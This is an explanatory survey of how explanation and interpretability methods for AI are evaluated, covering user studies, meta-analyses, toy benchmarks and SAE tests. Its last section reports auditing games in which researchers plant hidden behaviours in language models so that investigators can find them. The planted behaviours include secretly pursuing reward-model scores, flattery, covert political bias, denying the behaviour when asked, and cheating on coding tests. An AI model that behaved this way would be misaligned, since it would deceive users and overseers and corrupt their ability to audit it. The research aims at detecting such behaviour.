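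| What participants saw | ImageNet (1,000 categories) | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Label and confidence only | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Heat map unrelated to the classifier | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Similar training images | 76.1 | 57.2 |

On ImageNet, people did significantly better with the similar images than with Grad-CAM, while the differences among the heat maps were not significant. The unrelated heat map is the most informative control, because if it works about as well as a real attribution, people are getting little from what the attribution shows about the classifier. For dog breeds, people did significantly worse with either Extremal Perturbation or the similar images than with the label and confidence alone.

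Nguyen and colleagues also estimated accuracy on ordinary pictures, with the classifier's mistakes at their natural frequency. The AI alone accepted every label whose confidence was above a fixed threshold, and on ImageNet it was right 80.8% of the time. People who saw the AI's confidence reached 84.8%, and those who also saw heat maps reached up to 88.8%. For dog breeds, the AI alone reached 81.1%, and people with heat maps did worse, in one case reaching only 76.5%.

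Nguyen and colleagues concluded that heat maps hurt performance at identifying dog breeds, because people who saw them did worse than the AI alone. But people who saw only the AI's confidence also did worse than the AI, so the heat maps cannot be the whole reason. Few laypeople can tell similar breeds apart, so letting them overrule a fairly good classifier will probably lower accuracy whatever else they are shown.

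On ordinary photographs of dogs, people who saw the similar images were right 82.9% of the time, more than with any other method. But on adversarial photographs the images were harmful, because they often showed a breed almost identical to the real one. Laypeople took this as confirmation and tended to accept the classifier's wrong labels. An evaluator who tested only ordinary photographs would have missed this harm.

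Nguyen and colleagues repeated the ImageNet test with 11 machine learning researchers. The six who saw similar images were right 76.7% of the time, and the five who saw Grad-CAM were right 68.0%. This is weak evidence that experts benefit more from similar images than from Grad-CAM, because so few people took part.

### Believing wrong predictions

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2022) tested more directly whether explanations help people tell right predictions from wrong ones. The main experiments used bird photographs and hid the species names, so participants had to rely on the explanations. Each experiment had 50 participants.

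In one task, people saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. With Grad-CAM, they believed 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones. With ProtoPNet, a classifier that points to training images resembling parts of the photograph, they believed 73.2% of the correct predictions and fewer of the wrong ones, though still 53.6%.

In the other task, people saw explanations for four possible species and picked the correct one, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. With Grad-CAM, they succeeded 71.2% of the time when the classifier was right, but only 26.4% of the time when it was wrong. A faithful explanation of a mistaken classifier shows what the classifier responded to, which may be little help in finding the right species, so the lower figure doesn't necessarily mean the heat maps are faulty.

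Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations lead people to trust even incorrect predictions, but they had no group without explanations. They argue that without species names such a group would have had no information to base its answers on, so they compared the results with chance instead. Chance is a reasonable baseline for picking one of four species, but not for measuring trust, because people might believe most predictions even without an explanation. In the meal study, which did have a comparison group, people who saw explanations rated their trust in the AI at 3.56 out of 5, against 3.17 for those who saw only its recommendations.

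Kim and colleagues' participants liked having explanations. They said they would choose a model without explanations only if it were 6.2 percentage points more accurate for a low-risk use, or 10.9 points more accurate for a high-risk one. If the explanations do not help them catch errors, this preference could lead them to choose a model that makes more mistakes.

### What the pooled results show

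*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences with Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a small correction for sample size. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

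People with AI did better than people alone, with a *g* of 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). But they did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, with a *g* of −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07). The table splits these results by whether people saw an explanation.

| | Number of results | Compared with people alone | Compared with the better of person and AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| With explanations | 142 | 0.62 (0.51 to 0.73) | −0.25 (−0.43 to −0.06) |
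| Without explanations | 228 | 0.65 (0.52 to 0.78) | −0.21 (−0.41 to −0.01) |

Explanations made almost no difference on average. If the two rows were independent, the interval for the difference in gain over people alone would run from about −0.20 to 0.14, which rules out a medium-sized benefit but not a small one. The comparison also mostly involves different experiments, and researchers may add explanations to harder tasks. A meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues avoids that problem by comparing AI predictions with and without explanations. According to *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), it shows that explanations based on features or rules often do not improve decisions.

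A better predictor of success was whether the person or the AI was better at the task. When people were better alone, the combination beat both, with a *g* of 0.46 (0.28 to 0.65). When the AI was better alone, the combination did worse than the AI, with a *g* of −0.54 (−0.71 to −0.37). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one study, with the same interface and an equally accurate AI. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. At classifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. They suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

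Newer results are more favourable to explanations. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53, 0.45 to 0.61) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35, −0.52 to −0.18). This time, the gain over people alone was larger when the AI gave an explanation (*p* = 0.002).

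That is a reason to test explanations from generative models separately, but not yet good evidence that they work. Vaccaro and colleagues call the analysis exploratory. They looked at many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of comparisons, and studies with explanations may differ in other ways. AI agents also selected the papers and extracted the results, with only small checks by people. Even if the association is real, the explanations could help people decide correctly while misrepresenting how the model reached its answer, because a language model's explanation often contains facts and arguments about the task itself.

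Explanations can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, explanations of varying persuasiveness did not meaningfully improve people's average accuracy. People relied more on the AI when given explanations, and their reliance on its wrong predictions rose at least as much as their reliance on its right ones. They also took longer to respond, and their response times varied more.

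### Starting from the job

Chen and Talwalkar (2023), in *Are model explanations useful in practice?*, recommend starting with the job instead of the explanation method. Their workflow has three steps:

1. Define a concrete use case with people who know the work.
2. Choose the explanation methods to test, along with suitable baselines that involve no explanation.
3. Compare the methods with the baselines, using cheaper tests to narrow the choice before a study with real users.

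The cheaper tests can include simulated users, which are models trained to make the decision from the same information.

Chen, Talwalkar and their collaborators first applied the workflow to fraud detection with Feedzai, a financial technology company. Professional fraud analysts reviewed past online purchases that the researchers already knew to be fraudulent or legitimate. In the baseline condition, the analysts saw the details of the purchase and the model's score. In the other conditions, they also saw a feature attribution from LIME, SHAP or Tree Interpreter. None of the three improved the analysts' decisions. The study comes close to the ideal design because it used real cases, real experts and a baseline that isolates the effect of the explanation. It was hard to organise because the analysts had to take time away from their normal work.

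The other use case was matching papers submitted to a conference with suitable reviewers. The researchers worked with an expert on peer review to design a substitute task, in which people picked which of several articles matched a short summary. Some participants saw highlighting from standard explanation methods. Most of them thought it helped, but they made significantly worse decisions than people who saw only the model's scores.

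In one example, the standard methods failed to highlight a phrase about rising river levels, the only detail that distinguished the right article from the others. The researchers then designed their own highlighting to mark the passages most similar to the summary. People who saw it did better than those who saw standard explanations or none. This highlighting only compares the texts, so it doesn't explain the model. Someone who wants to improve decisions should therefore include such a baseline, because it may beat every explanation. The substitute task is still quite different from real peer review, and Chen and Talwalkar plan to test the highlighting in more realistic settings.

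### What a null result can mean

If an explanation makes no measurable difference, the study may have been too small. To detect a rise from 76% to 81% in the invented example, the company would need about 73 programmers per group, each making 50 decisions, if answers from the same person had a correlation of 0.05. Few studies with experts are that large. But if the confidence interval is narrow enough to rule out a worthwhile gain, the lack of benefit has several possible causes, which call for different responses.

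An application study cannot establish whether an explanation is true, because people can ignore a true explanation or benefit from a false one. The researcher has to test faithfulness separately, for example with a removal test or in a toy environment.

A true explanation can also be hard for people to use. ProtoTree, another of the bird classifiers in *HIVE*, compares parts of a photograph with stored image patches and follows a decision tree to a species. Its explanation shows the steps the model takes, but the full tree has 511 decision points. People in a pilot study found the tree overwhelming, so Kim and colleagues simplified the task to the last two decisions, which led to one of four species. Participants still picked the right one only 33.8% of the time.

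The participants understood decision trees, since they answered 86.5% of questions about a simple example correctly. The main problem was probably the comparisons with the stored patches. People's ratings of how similar two patches looked had a correlation of only 0.06 with the model's, so a neater layout would not have fixed the problem.

Some tasks do not need explanations. *Explanations are a Means to an End* re-analyses a study in which people judged whether texts were positive or negative. It finds that an ideal decision-maker would do very little better with people's own judgements and the explanations than with the judgements alone. In a study of deceptive texts, by contrast, all three kinds of explanation improved people's decisions. The paper recommends running a pilot without explanations to find out what information people are missing, then choosing explanations that supply it.

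Finally, over-reliance can cancel out an explanation's benefit. An explanation might help people accept more of the AI's right answers while leading them to accept more of its wrong ones, leaving average accuracy unchanged. Reporting *r* and *w* separately would reveal this. One remedy is to have people make a preliminary decision before they see the AI's recommendation. Buçinca and colleagues cite a study by Green and Chen in which people performed best when they did this.

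People may also need practice to learn when an explanation is a warning sign. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) lists ten studies that gave participants feedback on their performance during the main task, some of which also provided explanations. Without feedback, participants cannot find out which explanations misled them, but a fraud analyst who later learns which purchases were fraudulent can. A null result from a single session without feedback may therefore not hold after a few months on the job.

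## Building a toy environment where the right explanation is known

Researchers can build the right explanation for a toy environment into the data that a model learns from, the model itself, or the activations that an SAE has to decompose. They can also train a hidden rule into a full language model, which is more realistic but gives them less control.

### A known rule in the data

The simplest approach is to generate the data from a rule:

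1. Choose the rule. For example, the label always equals the feature *x*<sub>1</sub>.
2. Generate examples that also contain features the rule does not use.
3. Train a model on them.
4. Run the attribution method on the trained model.
5. Check whether the method gives the most credit to the features in the rule.

The last step is mistaken because the model may have learned something other than the rule the researcher used to make the labels. For example, a second feature, *x*<sub>2</sub>, might equal *x*<sub>1</sub> in 95% of examples, and the model might use only *x*<sub>2</sub>.

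| *x*<sub>1</sub> | *x*<sub>2</sub> | Share of examples | Label | Model's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 47.5% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 47.5% | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 2.5% | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 2.5% | 1 | 0 |

The model is right 95% of the time, so nothing looks wrong. An attribution that assigns all the importance to *x*<sub>2</sub> is correct for this model, but an evaluator who grades by the rule will mark it wrong and give full marks to an attribution that names *x*<sub>1</sub>, which the model doesn't use.

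Changing the two features separately exposes the mistake. When both are 1, the model outputs 1. Setting *x*<sub>1</sub> to 0 leaves the output at 1, but setting *x*<sub>2</sub> to 0 changes it to 0, so the answer key for this model should list *x*<sub>2</sub>. This test is more informative because the features differ in 5% of the training examples. If *x*<sub>2</sub> had always equaled *x*<sub>1</sub>, the changed inputs would be unlike anything the model had seen, and its output on them might be poor evidence of how it normally works.

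Changing one feature at a time can still miss features that the model uses. Suppose a model outputs 1 whenever *either* feature is 1. If both features start at 1, changing only one of them leaves the output the same, although changing both would alter it. An evaluator should therefore also change features together, or repeat the test from several starting points.

The same mismatch occurs with real networks. In *XAI-Units*, a set of small tests for attribution methods, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) trained image classifiers to recognise shapes on textured backgrounds. When every shape appeared equally often on every background, three attribution methods placed 94% to 96% of a convolutional network's attribution inside the shape. When some shapes appeared more often on particular backgrounds, that share fell to between 50% and 53%, while the network's accuracy rose from 86.2% to 92.5%. The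 network had probably learned to use the background. An answer key that contains only the shape would penalise the attribution methods for reporting this.

Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, tried to prevent the mismatch when they designed their data. They placed six kinds of geometric shape on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books and used the same backgrounds for every kind. The background therefore could not help a model tell the shapes apart, and the models they tested reached about 99% accuracy on new backgrounds. This makes it safe to mark attribution on the background as an error. But their answer key covers the whole shape, and a model might recognise a triangle from one corner. An accurate attribution would then highlight only that corner and lose marks.

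### Measuring the answer on the trained model

A more reliable option is to use artificial data but measure the answer key on the model. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, did this with computer-generated birds that have five removable parts: beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. The procedure is:

1. Design several versions of each part. FunnyBirds has 4 beaks, 3 kinds of eyes, 6 wings, 4 feet and 9 tails, which gives 2,592 possible birds. Choose 50 of them as species.
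2. Generate images with random viewpoints, lighting and background objects. There are 50,000 for training and 500 for testing.
3. Include birds with missing parts in the training images. If the remaining parts fit several species, treat all of these as correct.
4. Train the model to name the species.
5. Generate each test image again without the beak, then without the eyes, and so on. Record how far the model's score for the species falls each time. These drops are the answer key.
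6. Add up the attribution inside each part and compare the result with the drops.

Step 3 solves the main problem with ordinary removal tests, which is that they give the model inputs unlike those it was trained on. A FunnyBirds model is trained on many birds without beaks, and the image shows the background where the beak would be, so there is no grey patch to affect the model's output.

The score for step 6 is ½ + ½ρ, where ρ is the average rank correlation between the attributions and the drops. If an attribution orders the five parts correctly except for swapping the first with the second and the fourth with the fifth, ρ is 0.8 and the score is 0.9. An attribution with no relation to the drops would score about 0.5, so a score of 0.6 is quite poor.

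Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of models and explanation methods, and all scored poorly on this measure. They often found the important parts but could not reliably rank them. The order of the methods also changed between types of network, so an evaluator should test on more than one type.

The birds also allow some tests without human participants. Hesse and colleagues examined 1,000 pairs of patches that ProtoPNet had matched between test images and training images. Only 510 pairs had the same bird part, such as a wing, in both patches, and 26.3% of the patches from test images did not touch a bird part. Hesse and colleagues note that this agrees with the findings of *HIVE*, which needed many participants.

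The drops are still a simplified answer. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that removing one part at a time treats the model as if it processed each part individually. With only 50 species, many parts are redundant. If the species were a random sample of the 2,592 birds, the beak, wings and tail alone would identify about four in five of the species. A model may use both the beak and the wings when either would be enough. Removing just one then changes little, so both parts get a low importance even though the model uses them.

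Another FunnyBirds test has a milder form of the *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub> problem. It lists every set of parts that would be enough to identify the species, and scores the explanation against the set it matches best. If either the beak and tail or the wings and feet would be enough, an explanation that names the beak and tail gets full marks even if the model used the wings and feet.

### The same idea for outlines and tables

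In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) extended this approach to three other kinds of data. They turned the birds into black-and-white silhouettes and dropped three species that differed from others only in colour. For time series, they traced each silhouette's outline and recorded each point's distance from the centre. To remove a wing from a time series, they removed it from the image and measured the outline again.

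For tables, they generated rows with three features between 0 and 1, in steps of 0.01. The label is 1 if

0.5 sin(π*x*<sub>1</sub>/2) + 0.25 sin(π*x*<sub>2</sub>/2) + 0.125 sin(π*x*<sub>3</sub>/2) > 0.6

and 0 otherwise. They measured a feature's importance by lowering it by one step and recording the change in the trained model's output, so the changed row is always a valid input.

Each method's score measures how much its attribution overlaps with the known correct explanation, where 1 is a perfect match. No method scored above 0.38 on silhouettes or 0.52 on time series. On tables, the plain gradient scored 0.98, while Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from a baseline input to the real one, scored only 0.64.

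That doesn't mean the plain gradient is the better method for tables. It measures the effect of a tiny change, which is almost exactly how the researchers defined the key. Integrated Gradients compares the input with a baseline, in this case zero. Take a row with *x*<sub>1</sub> = 1, *x*<sub>2</sub> = 0.5 and *x*<sub>3</sub> = 0, and a model that computes the sum above:

| Change | Effect of *x*<sub>1</sub> on the sum | Effect of *x*<sub>2</sub> on the sum |
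|---|---|---|
| Lower the feature by 0.01 | 0.00006 | 0.0028 |
| Set the feature to 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 |

*x*<sub>2</sub> is about 45 times as important as *x*<sub>1</sub> with the small change, but *x*<sub>1</sub> is nearly three times as important as *x*<sub>2</sub> with the large one. Both answers are correct for the same model, so before comparing methods, an evaluator has to decide which change users care about. Methods designed to measure a different change should then be left out or have their scores reported separately.

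An answer key measured on the model does not require the model to be accurate. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues' time-series classifier was right only about 63% of the time, but they could still measure what it relied on.

All these datasets leave out most of the complexity of natural data. A real photograph doesn't come with a list of five parts, and nobody can remove a bird's wing from it and see exactly what was behind. Hesse and colleagues tried realistic backgrounds and textured parts, and found that these hardly affected their results because the networks learned to ignore them. But real species also vary from bird to bird and overlap in ways that the artificial ones don't.

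### Networks built by hand

If a researcher sets the weights directly, there is no doubt about what the model learned. XAI-Units pairs artificial tables with small handcrafted networks, each of which shows one kind of behaviour. To build such a test:

1. Choose a behaviour, such as a weighted sum or an interaction between two features.
2. Set the weights so that the network computes it exactly.
3. Generate inputs for it.
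4. Work out the right attributions from the formula.
5. Run the attribution methods and measure their average squared error.

For a network that computes a weighted sum, *y* = *w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + …, the right attribution for *x*<sub>1</sub> is the drop in *y* when *x*<sub>1</sub> becomes 0, which is *w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub>. Every method Lee and colleagues tested was almost perfect on this network.

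Interactions are harder because there can be several reasonable answers. Suppose the weight on a person's income is 1 if they are young and 3 if they are old. For an old person with an income of 2, the output is 6. XAI-Units first sets income to 0, so the output falls from 6 to 0, and then changes the age, which no longer affects the output. Income gets a credit of 6 and age gets 0. Changing the age first would lower the output from 6 to 2, so age would get 4 and income would get 2.

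Shapley values, a standard way to divide credit, average over both orders and give 4 to income and 2 to age. An evaluator using the XAI-Units key would count this as an error. On the handcrafted interaction network, three gradient-based methods had an error of 0, while a method that estimates Shapley values had an error of 0.073. Most of this difference probably comes from the order the benchmark uses, not from a false description of the network. A researcher who knows all the weights still has to choose how to divide the credit.

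### Programs compiled into transformers

Handcrafting a network is practical for ten input features, but very laborious for a transformer that works through several steps. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, automated it. Tracr is a compiler, a program that translates code, and its output is the weights of a transformer. The researcher writes an algorithm in RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to what transformer layers can do. Tracr then:

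1. breaks the program into operations and records which ones depend on which;
2. works out every value that each operation could produce;
3. turns each operation into either an attention head or an MLP layer;
4. arranges these parts in layers so that every input is ready when a later part needs it;
5. reserves separate positions in the activations for each variable;
6. fills in the weights.

One example calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter "x". For the text "xacx", the right outputs are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. In the compiled transformer, an MLP marks each "x" with a 1 and every other letter with a 0, and an attention head then averages these marks. The other two layers do nothing. Of the 14 positions in the activations, 12 hold the input, one holds the marks and one holds the fraction. A method that searches for circuits should therefore return only this MLP and this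 attention head.

The main weakness of Tracr is that compiled transformers are very different from trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and each variable gets its own dimensions, so there is no superposition. A method could do well on Tracr simply because the network contains almost nothing besides the mechanism the method is supposed to find.

Lindner and colleagues tried to make the networks more realistic by compressing the activations into fewer positions, so that variables had to overlap. But components that contained only zeros before compression still do afterward.

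### Trained networks with a known circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, combined a known circuit with trained weights. Their benchmark has 86 small transformers. For 85 of these, the circuit came from a Tracr program. The other performs a simplified version of the name task that MIB also uses. They made each network in four steps:

1. Take the compiled program as a reference.
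2. Create a new transformer with more attention heads than the program needs. Match each part of the program to a part of the new network, and leave the rest unmatched.
3. Train the new network to meet three requirements at once. It must give the right answer. When the researchers swap in the activation of a matched part from another input, the output must change just as it does when they make the same swap in the reference. When they swap an unmatched part, the output must stay right for the original input.
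4. Stop when the network passes every swap test on new inputs.

The third requirement is their addition to an older training method. Without it, one unmatched part might add 5*x* to the output and another subtract 5*x*. The network would give the right answers and respond correctly to swaps of the matched parts, but swapping either of these unmatched parts alone would change the output. A method that included them in the circuit would describe the network correctly but not match the answer key. In some networks trained by the older method, parts outside the intended circuit did have large effects on the output.

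The distribution of weights in the new networks is much closer to that of ordinary trained transformers. Gupta and colleagues also checked whether ACDC, a circuit-finding method that tests connections one at a time, behaves similarly on both kinds of network. They used it to select parts to disable and measured how accuracy changed as they made the selection stricter. On all 11 tasks they examined, the pattern in ordinary trained networks was closer to that in InterpBench networks than to that in Tracr networks.

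A comparison on 16 of the networks clearly separated methods that earlier comparisons had not. ACDC did better (*p* ≈ 0.0004) than subnetwork probing, which learns which parts of the network it can switch off. Estimating the effect of each swap from a single gradient did poorly, while averaging the gradient over several steps came close to ACDC. On the known circuit in MIB, however, the single gradient did slightly better than one of the averaged versions, so a ranking from one set of toy networks may not hold for another.

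InterpBench does not contain naturally learned weights either, because its networks were trained to keep each step in its assigned place. Ordinary training rewards only right answers, so a network can spread a step over many heads or do it twice. InterpBench could therefore favour methods that look for one component per job, and nobody knows how often ordinary networks are organised this way.

### Known features in the activations

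A test for SAEs doesn't need a model at all, because an SAE only ever receives activations. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, generate artificial activations from a known list of features. Their standard version works as follows:

1. Create 16,384 random directions in a space with 768 dimensions, and adjust them slightly to reduce the overlap. Each direction is one feature.
2. Make some features common and others rare, with probabilities from 40% down to 0.05%.
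3. For each activation, draw the active features at random, in such a way that some tend to occur together.
4. Apply a hierarchy to 10,880 of the features. A feature such as "golden retriever" can be active only if its parent, "dog", is active too. At most one child of each parent can be active at a time.
5. Multiply each active feature's direction by a strength and add up the results.

The activation is *a* = *c*<sub>1</sub>*d*<sub>1</sub> + *c*<sub>2</sub>*d*<sub>2</sub> + … + *b*, where *d*<sub>i</sub> is the direction of feature *i*, *c*<sub>i</sub> is its strength, and *b* is a constant. On average, about 34 of the strengths are nonzero. Training an SAE on 200 million of these activations takes 15 to 20 minutes on one high-end graphics processor, so a researcher can test many designs in a day.

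Two scores measure whether the SAE found the true features. The first, matched cosine similarity, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call MCC, compares the directions of the latents with those of the features. The cosine is 1 if a latent and a feature point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. MCC pairs each latent with a different feature so that the total similarity is as high as possible, then averages the similarity over the pairs.

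F1 compares when the latent and the feature are active. Precision is the share of a latent's activations on which its feature is really active. Recall is the share of the feature's appearances that the latent catches. F1 combines them as

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

and the final score is the average over all latents.

For example, suppose there are three features, "dog", "cat" and "red", at right angles to each other. Each is active in 20 of 100 activations, and dogs and cats never occur together. An SAE has learned three latents:

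| Latent | Feature | Cosine | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: active exactly when "dog" is | dog | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| B: active on all cats and all dogs | cat | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.67 |
| C: active on half of the red things | red | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Average | | 0.93 | | | 0.78 |

Latent B is a mixture, so both its direction and its activity are partly wrong. Latent C points in exactly the right direction but misses half of the red things. Only the F1 score shows this error, so a researcher needs both scores. Two latents can count for the same feature under F1, so SynthSAEBench also reports how many different features the latents represent.

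The scale for matched cosine similarity effectively starts at about 0.15, because with so many features in 768 dimensions, even a random direction has that cosine with the nearest one. The score also covers only the features that are matched to a latent. The standard SAE has 4,096 latents, so it could get a perfect 1.0 while missing the other 12,288 features.

### Good reconstruction without the true features

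No SAE in SynthSAEBench recovered the features perfectly. Matryoshka SAEs did best, with an F1 of about 0.88. Their first 128 latents must rebuild the activation on their own, then the first 512, and so on, which encourages the early latents to represent general concepts. For comparison, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained simple classifiers to detect the 4,096 most common features, using the right answers as labels. The classifiers' average F1 was 0.974. The labels gave them a large advantage over the SAEs, but the result shows that the activations contained the information needed to detect these features.

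Matryoshka SAEs were also relatively bad at rebuilding the activations. Matching Pursuit SAEs were the best at this, but had low scores for both direction and F1. An ordinary SAE chooses all its active latents at once, while a Matching Pursuit SAE chooses the latent that best fits the activation, subtracts its contribution, and repeats this on what is left a fixed number of times. Because the true directions overlap, the SAE can find combinations of latents that add up to nearly the right activation but don't match the features that produced it.

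To test this explanation, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536. With fewer dimensions, the features overlap more, and the other SAEs rebuilt the activations less accurately, as expected. But Matching Pursuit SAEs rebuilt them more accurately even as their scores for finding the features fell, so a researcher who measured only reconstruction would have concluded that these SAEs had improved.

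Korznikov and colleagues found an even larger gap with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. Three kinds of SAE rebuilt 67% to 73% of the variation in the activations but recovered almost none of the features. The small number of dimensions probably made this test unusually hard. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate the typical overlap between a feature and its nearest neighbour as roughly √(ln *N* / *D*) for *N* features in *D* dimensions. By this formula, the overlap in this test is about 2.5 times as large as in SynthSAEBench. Even so, a fourth kind of SAE recovered nearly all the features in one version of the test.

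Researchers can also use known features to check the automatic scores they apply to real SAEs. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) does this with SynthSAEBench.

No one has proved that real models store concepts the way the generator assumes. The generator represents every concept as a single direction, but some concepts in real models may need several dimensions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also had to guess how many features there are, how strongly they are correlated and how deep the hierarchy goes. They warn that real networks may contain "unknown unknowns" that nobody has thought to include.

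SynthSAEBench reproduces several patterns from SAEs trained on real language models, including the good features and poor reconstruction of Matryoshka SAEs. This is some evidence that its generator captures something relevant to real models. The evidence would be stronger if the benchmark had shown a pattern before anyone found it in a real model.

### Does failing a simple test matter?

The people who build toy environments know they are unrealistic, but argue that failing on a simple case with a known answer still shows a fault in a method. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call SynthSAEBench a lower-bound test. SAEs are designed for activations that are sums of a few directions, so an SAE that fails when this is true by construction is unlikely to work on a real model. Hesse and colleagues defend their benchmark similarly, as do Lee and colleagues.

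One of the handcrafted classifiers in XAI-Units has features that add the same amount to the score of every class. These features should get no credit, because only the differences between the scores affect the final probabilities. But DeepLIFT, an attribution method that compares an input with a reference input, gave them a lot of credit, with an average squared error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced this to Captum, a popular software library, which applied one of DeepLIFT's steps in the wrong place. After they corrected it, the error fell to 0. On ordinary trained networks the faulty version had an error of only 0.002, so a test on those networks would probably have missed the problem.

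However, a toy environment can exaggerate a real fault in an explanation method. In another handcrafted network, one feature cancels the effect of another by switching off the neuron they share. The gradient is then zero, so gradient-based methods give no credit to either feature. Three of these methods had an error of 0.175 on this network, but only 0.060 to 0.108 on networks trained on the same task. Lee and colleagues suspect that training spreads the conflict over many neurons, so the gradient is rarely exactly zero.

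The lower-bound argument also requires the toy case to be easier than the real one in every way that matters, and SynthSAEBench may not be. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso calculate that its features overlap more than trillions of features would in a large modern language model. Its SAEs have only a quarter as many latents as there are features, which rewards them for mixing features together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reply that real SAEs are also too small for the number of concepts in a real model, but nobody knows that number.

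Researchers can vary such choices one at a time to find out how much a failure depends on them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did this with the strength of the correlations, the depth of the hierarchy and how often features are active. Each time, Matryoshka SAEs came closest to the true features overall and Matching Pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction. In one partial exception, the oldest and simplest design, which just penalises large activations, had the highest matched cosine similarity when the strength of each feature varied a lot. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso do not know why.

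## Planting hidden behaviours in language models and asking whether the results carry over

Researchers can plant a behaviour in a full language model through extra training, so that they know the right answer when they test explanation methods on it. They call the result a model organism. An explanation method does well if it helps someone who doesn't know the behaviour to find it. Success shows that the method can find planted behaviours, but most users care about behaviours that nobody planted.

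### Auditing games

In an auditing game, the organisers plant a behaviour in a model and ask other people, or AI agents, to work out what it is. Because the organisers know the answer, they can mark the investigators' conclusions. To measure how much a tool helps, they run the game with and without it and compare success rates.

In the best-known game, Marks and colleagues (2025) gave four teams a language model with a hidden objective. The objective was to get high scores from reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. SAEs were among the tools available, and *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) credits the success to inspecting active latents.

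This result was encouraging for SAEs, but only four teams took part. Three successes out of four give a 95% confidence interval of 19% to 99% for the true success rate. The teams could also choose among several techniques, so the result does not show how much any one technique helped.

Games with human investigators are hard to repeat because a team that has learned the answer cannot play again with a different tool, so every comparison needs new skilled investigators. By the formula for simulation tests, distinguishing a 75% success rate from a 50% one would take about 55 teams per condition. Bricken and colleagues avoided this problem in 2025 by having AI agents investigate the model from the original game. An agent can start each run with no memory of earlier ones, so researchers can repeat the game as often as their budget allows.

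### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models for AI agents to investigate. They planted 14 behaviours, including flattering the user, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. For each behaviour, they trained some models on conversations that demonstrate it and others on invented documents that describe it. Each kind of model comes in two versions, one less likely to admit the behaviour when questioned.

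The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It could always chat with the target model, and in 12 of the 13 set-ups it had one extra tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and a language model judged whether any of them described the planted behaviour. Ten guesses make success fairly easy, but the rule was the same for every tool. Each set-up had 16 runs per target model.

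With chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The three best tools each used a helper model to write inputs for the target model, without using the target's internals. The most successful, at 58.0%, had the helper write many openings for the target to continue as plain text. The other two reached 53.2% and 51.6%. When the agent had to write the inputs itself, the same three techniques did no better than chat. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it.

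Tools that read or changed activations helped with only one of the four groups of models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for models that were trained on documents and were more willing to admit their behaviour. For the more willing models trained on conversations, the rate stayed at about 34%. For the less willing models, the tools lowered the rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points under both kinds of training. SAEs gave little benefit overall in any group.

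Some tools had large effects on individual models that the averages do not show. For one model with planted scepticism about AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with an SAE, whose latents pointed it towards AI policy. It succeeded in 14 runs with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, and in 15 with each of two tools that only send text to the target. A researcher who tested only the SAE on this model would have reported a large improvement without learning that other tools worked better.

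The agent can also cause a low success rate. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. The SAE showed latents about the input and output formats of competitive programming, which was a good clue, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and never tested for the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. A stronger investigator than Haiku 4.5 might make better use of the same latents, so the results measure how well each tool works with this agent.

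### Pando and the comparison with plain questioning

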